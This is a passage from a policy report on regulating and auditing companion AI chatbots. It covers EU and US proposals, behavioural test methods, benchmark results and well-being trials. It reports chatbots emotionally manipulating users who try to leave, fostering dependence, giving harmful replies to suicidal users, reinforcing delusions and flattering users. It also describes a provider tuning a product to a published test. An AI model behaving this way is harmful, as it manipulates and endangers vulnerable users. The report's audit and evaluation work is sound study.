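The rule limiting memory should weaken attachment, because a companion that remembers its user's fears and favourite songs feels more like a friend. But if a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, a chatbot that has forgotten them by morning could miss a warning sign. The safety exception is meant for such cases, but it also gives providers a reason to keep records of children's most sensitive conversations. Someone would have to check that providers use those records only for safety.

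### Who would check the provider's risk assessment?

In July 2026, a report requested by the Commission recommended requiring digital services, including AI companions, to show that they are safe for minors, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). When the Commission presented the KIDS Act, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen likewise said that platforms must prove they have designed their services to be safe for under-18s.

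For companion AI, that proof would start with the provider's own risk assessment. Neither Galissaire nor Roeingh mentions an outside auditor when describing Article 14, so the arrangement looks much like internal control. Chatbots would come under the AI Act's supervision, so national authorities and, for some systems, the AI Office could investigate them.

The exemption for small firms makes this weaker. Dependency develops over weeks or months, so monitoring after release is more likely to reveal it than testing before launch. A company with fewer than 50 staff can still run an app used by large numbers of teenagers, and it would not have to monitor for dependency after release.

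The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) welcomes the proposal, including its single framework for companions and general chatbots. But it calls for the protections to be "independently verified", which suggests that the institute does not think the current text guarantees this.

Others object to the rules on age. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, asks why the proposal would generally stop children under 13 from having social media accounts but let them use companions under parental control. Galissaire cites a YouGov survey of 970 French children and teenagers, in which 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they regularly used AI companions. In the same survey, only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with generative AI, so parental controls may protect children less than the Commission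 hopes. The European Parliament had earlier called for a stricter rule that would require parental consent for anyone under 16 to use companions that pose risks to minors.

The technology industry has concentrated on age checks. *EU Online Age Checks Make Privacy Trade-Offs Unavoidable, CCIA Europe Warns* (Peters, 2026) sets out the objection of CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies. The concern is legitimate, since a companion that must check users' ages may have to collect more data about people who already tell it their secrets. Trade associations have also urged all 27 member states to put the EU law ahead of national measures (CCIA, *Prioritise completing the EU KIDS Act over pursuit of national measures*). Companies would then face one set of rules instead of several, but children might have to wait longer for any protection.

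### What the Digital Fairness Act could add

The KIDS Act would not help lonely adults. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, could help them because it belongs to consumer law and so isn't limited to children. Like the KIDS Act, it has no legal force until the Parliament and the Council adopt it. Two months before the proposal, Galissaire expected it to address many of the same design practices, including features that encourage compulsive use. Rules against such practices could cover a companion that makes an adult feel guilty for cancelling a subscription, but banning a practice does not by itself require an audit.

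*Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, published by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues that the Digital Fairness Act should go further. It recommends limits on advertising in AI products that people use for emotional support, and a duty of care for companies that offer AI in emotionally sensitive settings. It also calls for independent assessment of AI companions, modelled on Euro NCAP, the programme that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings.

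Euro NCAP ratings inform buyers and put pressure on manufacturers, but a car with a poor rating can still be sold if it meets the legal requirements. A similar scheme for companion AI would be a third-party audit without a notified body's power to keep a product off the market. It could start sooner than a new certification system and would give parents better information than the company's own description. But nobody has a way to measure dependency that is as simple as a crash test, which measures damage to a dummy within a fraction of a second.

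The think tank also argues that medical device law makes it harder to gather better evidence, because a company that lets researchers study a chatbot in a clinic risks having it classed as a medical device. This risk may discourage some companies, but it looks smaller than the think tank suggests. A chatbot's classification depends on the purpose its maker intends, and a study of whether a companion harms people does not obviously make that purpose medical.

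### California's SB 243 and a bill in the US Senate

California already has a law on companion AI, SB 243, signed in October 2025. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have and publish a procedure for conversations about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

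Earlier versions of the bill also required regular third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The law instead lets people sue an operator if a violation injures them. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that an invited auditor might never see, but only after someone is harmed.

The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Curtis and Schiff that has not become law, would require independent audits of certain AI systems nationwide. It would also require parental settings and safety by design, and ban advertising that targets children. If Congress passed the bill and the EU adopted the KIDS Act in its present form, a company whose chatbot was covered by both could need an outside auditor for its American users while assessing the risks to European children itself.

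## How can an audit test what a companion AI says and does?

An auditor can test a companion AI by holding conversations with it and grading its replies. This behavioural test requires no access to the model's parameters or training data. The methods come from academic researchers, companies and a few public bodies. A provider could also use them for the risk assessment in the proposed EU KIDS Act.

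Most tests follow six steps:

1. **Define the behaviour.** "Creates dependency" is too vague to grade. "Begs a user who says goodbye to stay" is something a reader can recognise in a single reply.
2. **Write the scenarios.** Clinicians help decide who the user is, what the user wants and what a safe reply would contain.
3. **Run the conversations.** The auditor sends a prepared message, or has another AI model play the user over many turns. Each scenario needs several runs, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time.
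4. **Grade the replies.** People or an AI model compare each reply with written criteria, called a rubric.
5. **Check the grader.** If an AI model does the grading, experts grade some of the same conversations without seeing its marks.
6. **Report the failure rate,** with its margin of error, the product version and the dates of the test.

### Discouraging the user from leaving

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. An AI model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies per app, starting a new account or conversation each time so that the app's memory of one test would not affect the next. Two of them then checked every reply for six tactics, such as complaining that the user was leaving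 too soon, claiming to be hurt, or hinting at something the user would miss.

The study found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. It found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app. The headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to about 31%.

The behaviour is easy to recognise, and the two readers almost always agreed on whether it was present. It also seems to keep people in the conversation longer. In a separate experiment with 1,161 paid adults, those who received a polite goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average, while those whose chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them stayed for 98 seconds. When the researchers read a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, they found that 75% of the users repeated that they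 wanted to leave.

The apps may have changed since 2025. The AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions* (2026) describes what researchers at Trinity College Dublin found when they used five companion apps, including Replika. The companions often reacted with hurt or confusion when a user left, and asked the user to justify leaving. The researchers counted examples but did not measure a rate, so their work can't show whether Replika still does this in 31% of cases. But they noticed things that a test of replies alone would miss. For example, Replika, Linky and Paradot give the "relationship" a score, and users unlock features such as more intimacy as the score rises.

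### Encouraging dependence or isolation

Dependence is harder to test for, because a single warm reply is little evidence of it. Roeingh suggests signs to look for, such as the companion presenting itself as irreplaceable or drawing a child away from other people.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of test items, built from 53 Reddit posts in which people described their attachment to a chatbot. Its 368 prompts cover 31 behaviours, such as giving the chatbot a name or preferring it to people. In one prompt, the user says the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them. OpenAI's o3-mini replied that it was "always ready to listen", though it also mentioned support from others. Anthropic's Claude put more weight on the user's human relationships.

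An AI grader labels how each reply strengthens companionship or sets boundaries. All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested in 2025 reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries. Those models are now out of date, and a companionship label does not mean that a reply is harmful. A grieving user may need warmth, and Kaffee and colleagues regard both emotional support and boundaries as important. An auditor who counted every warm reply as a failure would push providers towards colder chatbots, which may not be safer.

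Single-prompt tests also miss what happens when a user persists. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) created 1,300 combinations of user, companion character and situation for *CompanionSafe*. One AI model played the user and pressed for a particular kind of harmful reply, such as manipulation or control. The model under test played the companion and was not told what the test was about.

Across ten models, the average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one exchange to 28.1% with seven. Among conversations that became unsafe within seven exchanges, only 16% did so in the first reply. With seven exchanges, the unsafe share was 5.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 8.1% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 57.9% for the older open model Qwen3-32B. These rates also include harms such as hate speech and sexual content, so they do not measure dependence alone.

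### Responding to suicidal statements

Early tests mostly used single questions. In an August 2025 study, ChatGPT gave direct answers to high-risk questions about suicide 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds*. It also referred users to an outdated hotline number, PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* reports. Providers have since replaced the models tested, and a wrong phone number is easy to fix.

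Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent comparison of companion apps with general chatbots in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Most of them work for a Singaporean government agency, and they tested the public versions of the products without the providers' help. An AI model played six users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, each at two stages, thinking about suicide and planning it. For each user and stage, it held ten 20-turn conversations with each product, or 120 per product. An AI grader then checked for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a plan or discouraging professional help.

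The table shows how many conversations contained at least five harmful instances. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for 120 independent conversations.

| Product, mid-2026 | Conversations with five or more harmful instances | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% | 86–96% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% | 79–92% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% | 78–90% |
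| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 75–88% |
| Replika | 76.7% | 68–83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 28–45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 11–24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 6–17% |

The gap between the companion apps and the two safest chatbots is far too large to be due to chance. The test can't show whether GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 is safer, because the gap between them could be due to chance. The character that posed as a therapist did no better than the one that posed as a bully.

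The result also depends heavily on the threshold the auditor sets for failure. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 46.7% of its conversations if a single harmful instance counts as a failure, but in 10% under a more lenient threshold. An auditor should therefore fix the threshold before the test.

Recognising a crisis did not guarantee a safe reply. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still reached five harmful instances in almost as many conversations. The companion apps became more harmful as the danger to the user grew. Replika averaged 6 harmful instances per conversation when the user was thinking about suicide and 18 when the user was planning it. Part of this increase may come from the grader, which could be more sensitive when the user is more explicit.

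The researchers created the simulated users for Singapore, and some of them speak Singlish, the local form of English. An auditor in the EU would need simulated users who write in European languages, and would have to check that the chatbot offers a crisis line in the user's country.

A larger study suggests that general chatbots have improved. Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in a mental health crisis. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide openly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with indirect requests, such as a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Clinicians working with the company Mpathic found a similar weakness in six major models, which mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled with subtle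 signs of risk (Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026)).

Transluce also found that a model may urge the user to seek help while supplying the harmful material in the same reply. Scienceline describes a 2025 test that graded 29 chatbots on whether and how they intervened, for example by suggesting a hotline. A rubric that only required a hotline would pass a reply that gives the number and then writes the farewell note. The Singaporean rubric avoids this by counting harmful behaviour even when the reply also contains something protective.

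### Reinforcing delusions

Delusions often develop over hundreds of messages, which makes them hard to simulate. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations instead. Eighteen people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots gave the researchers their chat histories. The researchers removed identifying details, selected 589 extracts of up to about 20 messages, and asked newer models to write the chatbot's next reply in each. An AI grader then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or professing romantic feelings for the user.

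The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had shown delusional behaviour in 86% of the replies the researchers scored. GPT-5.4 did so in 16% and one version of Grok 4.20 in 70%. Newer and larger models were not always better. Anthropic's large Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship-building behaviour nearly twice as often as its small Claude Haiku 4.5 (27% against 14%).

These percentages do not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose extracts in which a chatbot had behaved badly. The newer models also had to continue from another chatbot's earlier replies, which they might never have written. The method is better for comparing models under the same bad conditions than for estimating how often any of them fails in ordinary use.

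It also shows that safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. When the researchers added another 350 messages from the same conversation before the extract, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A test of 20 messages would miss that increase, and regular users of a companion can exchange far more than 350.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

An AI model can play thousands of suicidal users without putting anyone at risk, but it may play them badly. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked how realistic the users were in VERA-MH, a test in which AI models play users from profiles written by clinicians. Mental health clinicians who read 90 of the conversations mostly found the simulated users' problems realistic, but they rated the way the users wrote 3 out of 5, and some said the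 users repeated themselves.

A more serious problem was how openly the simulated users spoke. The researchers told some to be frank about suicidal thoughts and others to hint at them, but the clinicians' ratings of their openness matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. A test with too few evasive users will make a chatbot look safer than it is, because chatbots tend to miss hints.

Simulated users can also provoke a chatbot more than real users would. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 810 conversations with 30 kinds of simulated user, such as someone with depression who relies on the chatbot emotionally. The AI model that played the user was told to provoke unsafe replies, and could end the conversation once it got one. This is a good way to find failures, but real users don't usually try to cause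 them, so the failure rate may be higher than in normal use. The same test with psychologically healthy simulated users found significantly less concerning behaviour, which suggests that the chatbots were responding to the users' vulnerability and not only to the provocation.

An auditor can make simulated users more realistic by having software check each message against the user's character before sending it. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used this method in 1,674 conversations with Replika and found that Replika's supportive or mirroring replies could reinforce harmful behaviour. An auditor can also compare simulated patients' answers to psychiatric questionnaires with those of real people, as *The Average Patient* (2026) does.

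Transluce went further by using patterns from real chats to make its simulated users more like real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, not the conversations themselves. This is probably better than guessing, but Transluce had to rely on what the companies chose to look for.

### How reliable are AI graders?

Grading 50,000 conversations by hand is impractical, so the grader is usually another AI model. In the VERA-MH study, three clinicians graded each conversation, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI grader's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. However, the four AI graders in the study caught only 77% to 85% of the cases that the clinicians rated as having high potential for harm.

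Clinicians' ratings aren't always a reliable standard either. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning individual replies were. The correlation between two clinicians was only 0.41, slightly lower than the 0.49 between a clinician and the AI grader. The grader's ratings were about as good as another clinician's, but an auditor can't be very certain about a single reply based on either one.

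How well an AI grader agrees with people seems to depend on how specific the question is. Liao, Li and colleagues asked their grader whether a conversation contained one defined behaviour, and it agreed almost perfectly with people (0.95). The grader in *DelusionEval*, which had to judge subtler behaviours, was right 77.9% of the time. In the Singaporean study, six experts reviewed the rubric's definitions, but the researchers don't report comparing the AI's grades with people's grades of the same conversations, so the AI's error rate there is unknown.

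Using several AI graders helps only in part. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) describes a reuse of the INTIMA criteria with three AI graders, in which all three disagreed with one another in only about 1.6% of judgements, but three models can make the same mistakes. An auditor should therefore have people read every serious failure the graders report, plus a random sample of the conversations they passed.

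### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose an auditor runs 300 independent conversations with suicidal users and finds no dangerous reply. The true failure rate could still be about 1%. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 safe conversations would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, the usual limit for calling a result implausible.

When a test finds no cases of a behavior, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives an approximate upper limit on its true rate. For example, Flourish's clean record in 200 farewells is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

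| Conversations without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure. In a test of only 300, a chatbot that fails at that rate would show no failures about three times in four. Yet across a million such conversations, it would fail about 1,000 times. That volume is plausible, since Bentley and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of roughly 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations indicate a suicide plan or intent.

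If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the auditor needs about 3,750 conversations to reach the same conclusion. The grader may also flag safe conversations. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe conversations, then 3,000 conversations will produce about 3 real failures and 30 false alarms. People can easily check 33 conversations, but an auditor who published the grader's raw figure without this check would overstate the failure rate about tenfold.

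The arithmetic also assumes that the conversations are independent, but repeated runs of the same scenario are not. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each scenario three times and got similar scores. If an auditor runs 300 scenarios ten times each, and results for the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 conversations provide only about as much information as 545 independent ones (3,000 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5). Writing more scenarios is usually better than repeating old ones, though it takes more of the clinicians' time.

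Even 3,000 well-chosen conversations provide little evidence about situations nobody thought to include. For example, a test with no Polish-speaking teenagers can't rule out a 10% failure rate among them.

### Updates and known tests

A companion can change soon after the test. Liao, Lim and colleagues point out that companies update companion apps and the models behind them without publishing version numbers. Their results describe the products as they were between May and July 2026, and several of the companies have released newer models since. An auditor can run a smaller set of the same conversations every week, which would reveal a sudden change but not a rare new failure.

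An audit of a companion should also test the app that people use. Many tests leave out part of it. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models through an API, a connection for software developers. The consumer app may add its own instructions, safety filters and memory of past conversations, and any of these could make the replies safer or more dangerous. The replicated benchmarks in *Beyond Simulations* (2026) have the same gap, although that study also examines 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot.

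Providers may also improve their scores by preparing for a published test. Spring Health, the company that employs Bentley and colleagues, helped develop VERA-MH and ran it on its own chatbot. The chatbot's score improved after the company updated its protocols, and the company now advertises that it scores 82 out of 100 and outperforms general-purpose chatbots. The changes may well have made the chatbot safer, since the criteria reflect good clinical practice. But the new score can't show whether the chatbot also improved in situations the test leaves out. An auditor should therefore publish the criteria but keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly.

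### What an auditor needs beyond public access

With an ordinary account, an auditor can prove that a companion fails in a particular way. Showing that the failure is rare among real users takes help from the provider:

- **A stable version:** the provider should identify the version under test, keep it available until the test ends and give notice of later changes.
- **Test accounts:** the auditor needs permission to send thousands of messages, and accounts for both adults and minors. Some should already contain months of conversation, because otherwise the auditor would have to spend months creating it.
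- **Details of the product:** these include the underlying model, the provider's instructions to it and the safety filters. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of its five apps disclosed which models they use.
- **Information about real use:** the auditor needs to know how long conversations last, which languages people use and how often they mention suicide, in order to choose realistic scenarios and give each one the right weight.
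- **Earlier tests:** the provider should hand over its own results, including failures, and say which benchmarks it used to improve the product.

Real conversations would be the best check on simulated ones, but they contain some of the most private things people write. Moore and colleagues released only short extracts because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer ones. With users' consent, an auditor could instead examine longer conversations on the provider's systems and take only the grades off them.

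A notified body assessing a companion AI that infers emotions from voices could demand further evidence and tests, but the auditor of a text-based one gets only what the provider agrees to share.

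## How can an audit show whether users are worse off?

A behavioural test can show that a companion AI sends messages begging users to stay, but not whether those messages make anyone lonelier. Some users will laugh at them and log off. Conversely, a chatbot whose replies all seem kind may still take up evenings that a user once spent with friends. To find out whether users are harmed, an auditor has to collect data on their lives as well as on the chatbot's replies.

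Researchers have used five methods to study whether chatbots leave users worse off: randomised trials, surveys that follow the same people for months, usage logs linked to questionnaires, comparisons before and after a product changes, and reports of individual incidents. A randomised trial gives the best evidence of cause because it assigns chatbots to participants at random. In the other four, people who use a companion chatbot heavily may differ from everyone else before they start.

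### What to measure

The table lists the main outcomes and the instruments used in two large trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025).

| Outcome | Meaning | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
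| Loneliness | Feeling isolated, however much company a person has | ULS-8 or UCLA-8, with eight questions each |
| Time with other people | Contact with family and friends | Lubben scale, six questions |
| Emotional dependence | Distress at being without the chatbot, and a feeling of needing it | ADS-9, nine questions |
| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use that damages health or social life | PCUS, a scale for chatbot use |
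| Clinical symptoms | Signs of depression and anxiety | PHQ-GAD-4, a short screening questionnaire |

Some of these outcomes can improve while others worsen, so an auditor should choose the main one before the study starts. Otherwise a provider could measure all five and advertise whichever improved. Two of the outcomes limit the choice of comparison group, since people without a chatbot can't report how much they depend on it. The screening questionnaire can show that symptoms have risen across a group, but it can't diagnose anyone.

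### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Each of the nine resulting groups had about 109 people by the end.

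On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. These advantages faded with heavier use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their own, but less dependent. All these differences were small.

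People who talked to the chatbot for longer did worse on all four outcomes: loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use. This is the most worrying result, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who loses a friend in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, without either causing the other.

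People with a voice chatbot talked for longer, probably in part because of the voice. Adjusting the results for minutes talked therefore removes some of the effect the trial set out to measure.

The trial also lost most of its participants, with only 981 of 2,539 finishing. Those who finished averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, whereas the European Policy Centre puts the average Character.AI user at 93 minutes. Most had never used a companion app. The small effects are therefore weak evidence that talking to a companion all evening is harmless.

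### What the usage logs added

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI and MIT also studied how people use ChatGPT outside experiments. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. No person read the conversations. The researchers also collected 4,076 survey responses from heavy users of the voice feature and a random sample of the feature's other users.

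Most users rarely or never showed these signs. Among about 6,000 heavy users, the signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Among about 400 users whose survey answers the researchers could link to logs, those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional signs in their conversations, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting something real.

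Over three months, most heavy users changed little, while small groups became either more or less emotional in how they used the chatbot. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused these changes. Auditors can use logs to find the few people they should worry about, but they need other evidence to learn what happens to those people.

### What the other trials compared

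The best evidence of benefit is for short-term relief. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared a session with an AI companion to doing nothing, watching online videos or talking to a person, and also followed users for seven days. Loneliness fell after people talked to the companion. The European Policy Centre cites clinical trials in which therapy chatbots reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders more than a waiting list did. *CoMPASS* (2026), which is mainly a benchmark of chatbot behaviour, lists two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

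In a longer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. But with about 90 people per group, the trial was probably too small to detect anything less than a fairly large effect.

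Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran a much larger trial, with 2,028 British adults over four weeks. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions, whose behaviour ranged from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions made people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than the colder versions did, and more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm version.

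The warmer versions briefly improved people's mood but had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health. For emotional health, the estimated effect was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores typically vary). This is good evidence that a month of short chats with a warmer chatbot does the average adult little harm.

A minority of users may still be harmed. The researchers also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more each week while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. The warmer versions produced about one extra case for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics. Because the pattern is based on trends in weekly and daily ratings, it is an early warning rather than a diagnosis.

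*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. They either discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. Users of the flattering version felt better after their conversations than users of the neutral one. But they became less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70, though they didn't spend less time with other people. A provider that measured only customer satisfaction would have seen an improvement and missed this decline.

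These results are easier to reconcile once the comparison groups are clear. An AI companion may help a lonely person more than a video does but less than a friend would. The European Policy Centre similarly argues that an hour with a companion matters more when it replaces time with friends than when it replaces scrolling.

To learn whether a new feature makes an AI companion more harmful, an auditor should compare the companion with and without the feature. If the question is whether the companion itself leaves people worse off, the auditor needs a comparison group that doesn't use it, and should record what those people do instead.

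### What happens over a year

No trial above gave people a chatbot for longer than four weeks, and dependence may take longer to develop. Surveys can cover longer periods. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people used chatbots more for company, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected later. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

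In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users at the start tended to remain so, and those who did had lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link. This fits the worry that AI companions displace friends. However, the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so people may instead have turned to the chatbot because they had lost company. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

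Both studies suggest a cycle in which lonely people seek out companions and then become lonelier, but neither can show how much the companions add to their loneliness.

### When a product changes or disappears

A sudden change to a product can work as a natural experiment because the company, not its users, decides when it happens. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 such changes, including Replika's removal of erotic role-play and OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. For 19 of them, it compares Reddit posts from before and after the change, adjusting for existing trends and for what people were writing in unrelated forums.

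After an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts by about 11%, though the second figure's margin of error includes zero. Suicidal expression rose more when users lost something that had sustained the relationship. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations.

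The averages are probably higher than they would be for product changes in general. Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut off all access or had already provoked a documented negative reaction. They also measured posts rather than people, and distressed users may have posted more.

Even accurate figures showing that losing an AI companion hurts users would not show that having one hurt them. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) studied the effect of starting to use one by comparing companion users on Reddit with users of general chatbots, users of voice assistants and people who posted about neither. Do and colleagues report that companion users began to express more distress in several ways, though in interviews users also described emotional support and a chance to practise social situations.

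Half of the 30 changes had safety or regulatory reasons. An auditor who recommends removing a harmful feature should therefore also check how the provider plans to remove it.

### Company figures and incident reports

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of crisis or attachment in a given week:

- **Possible psychosis or mania:** 0.07% of users.
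- **Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent:** 0.15%.
- **Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT:** 0.15%.

Figures like these can show how many people a safeguard has to reach, and may reveal a trend if the company keeps its method the same. They can't establish that the chatbot caused any of the crises, because any group of hundreds of millions of people includes many in crisis.

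These rates are also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Because the signs are so rare, a few false alarms can inflate the measured rate, as they can when an AI model grades simulated conversations.

OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut undesirable replies by 65% to 80%. The reduction is welcome, but the estimate covers only replies, so the company would have to follow users to learn whether fewer of them came to harm.

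Incident reports describe a few people in detail but give no total number of users to compare them with. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. The European Policy Centre reports that, according to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him. A single case like this can reveal a failure that no tester had imagined, and may be reason enough to act. But the number of lawsuits depends on publicity and on who can afford a lawyer, so it is a poor guide to how common the harm is.

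### How many people does a trial need?

The number of people a trial needs depends mostly on how small an effect it should detect. Researchers usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size at the 5% significance level. When a trial compares average scores between two groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly 15.7 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations.

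| Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | About 400 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | About 1,600 |
| A serious outcome rising from 1% to 1.5% | About 7,750 |

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 0.2 standard deviations of loneliness was about 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 4, equivalent to each person moving up about one step on one of the eight questions. Small shifts matter across a large population. If 5% of users are severely lonely, an increase of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness would raise the share to about 6.1%, or 110,000 more people among 10 million users.

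The last row of the table shows why trials rarely settle questions about self-harm. Even with 15,500 participants, the trial would compare about 78 cases with 116.

Dropouts and extra outcomes add to these numbers. If as many people left as in the MIT and OpenAI trial, the researchers would have to recruit more than 1,000 per group to finish with 400. In *Tailored to you*, a five-day Google DeepMind trial of personalised chatbots, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) planned for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations at 90% power. About 235 would have been enough for a single outcome, but the team was testing several and had to guard against chance findings. Measuring people at the start as well as the end reduces the number needed, by about half if the two scores have a correlation of 0.7.

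Averages can also hide harm to a minority of users. If a feature harms one user in ten by half a standard deviation and leaves the rest unaffected, the average effect is 0.05 standard deviations, and a trial needs about 6,300 people per group to detect it. Recruiting the people most likely to be harmed would be more efficient. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests that these are people with few social ties who go to a companion for emotional support.

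### Trials with minors and people at risk

The people most likely to be harmed are also the hardest to study ethically. An auditor can't justify giving suicidal teenagers a chatbot that may make them worse to measure the effect. The large trials above recruited adults from the general population, so they provide little evidence about children or people in crisis.

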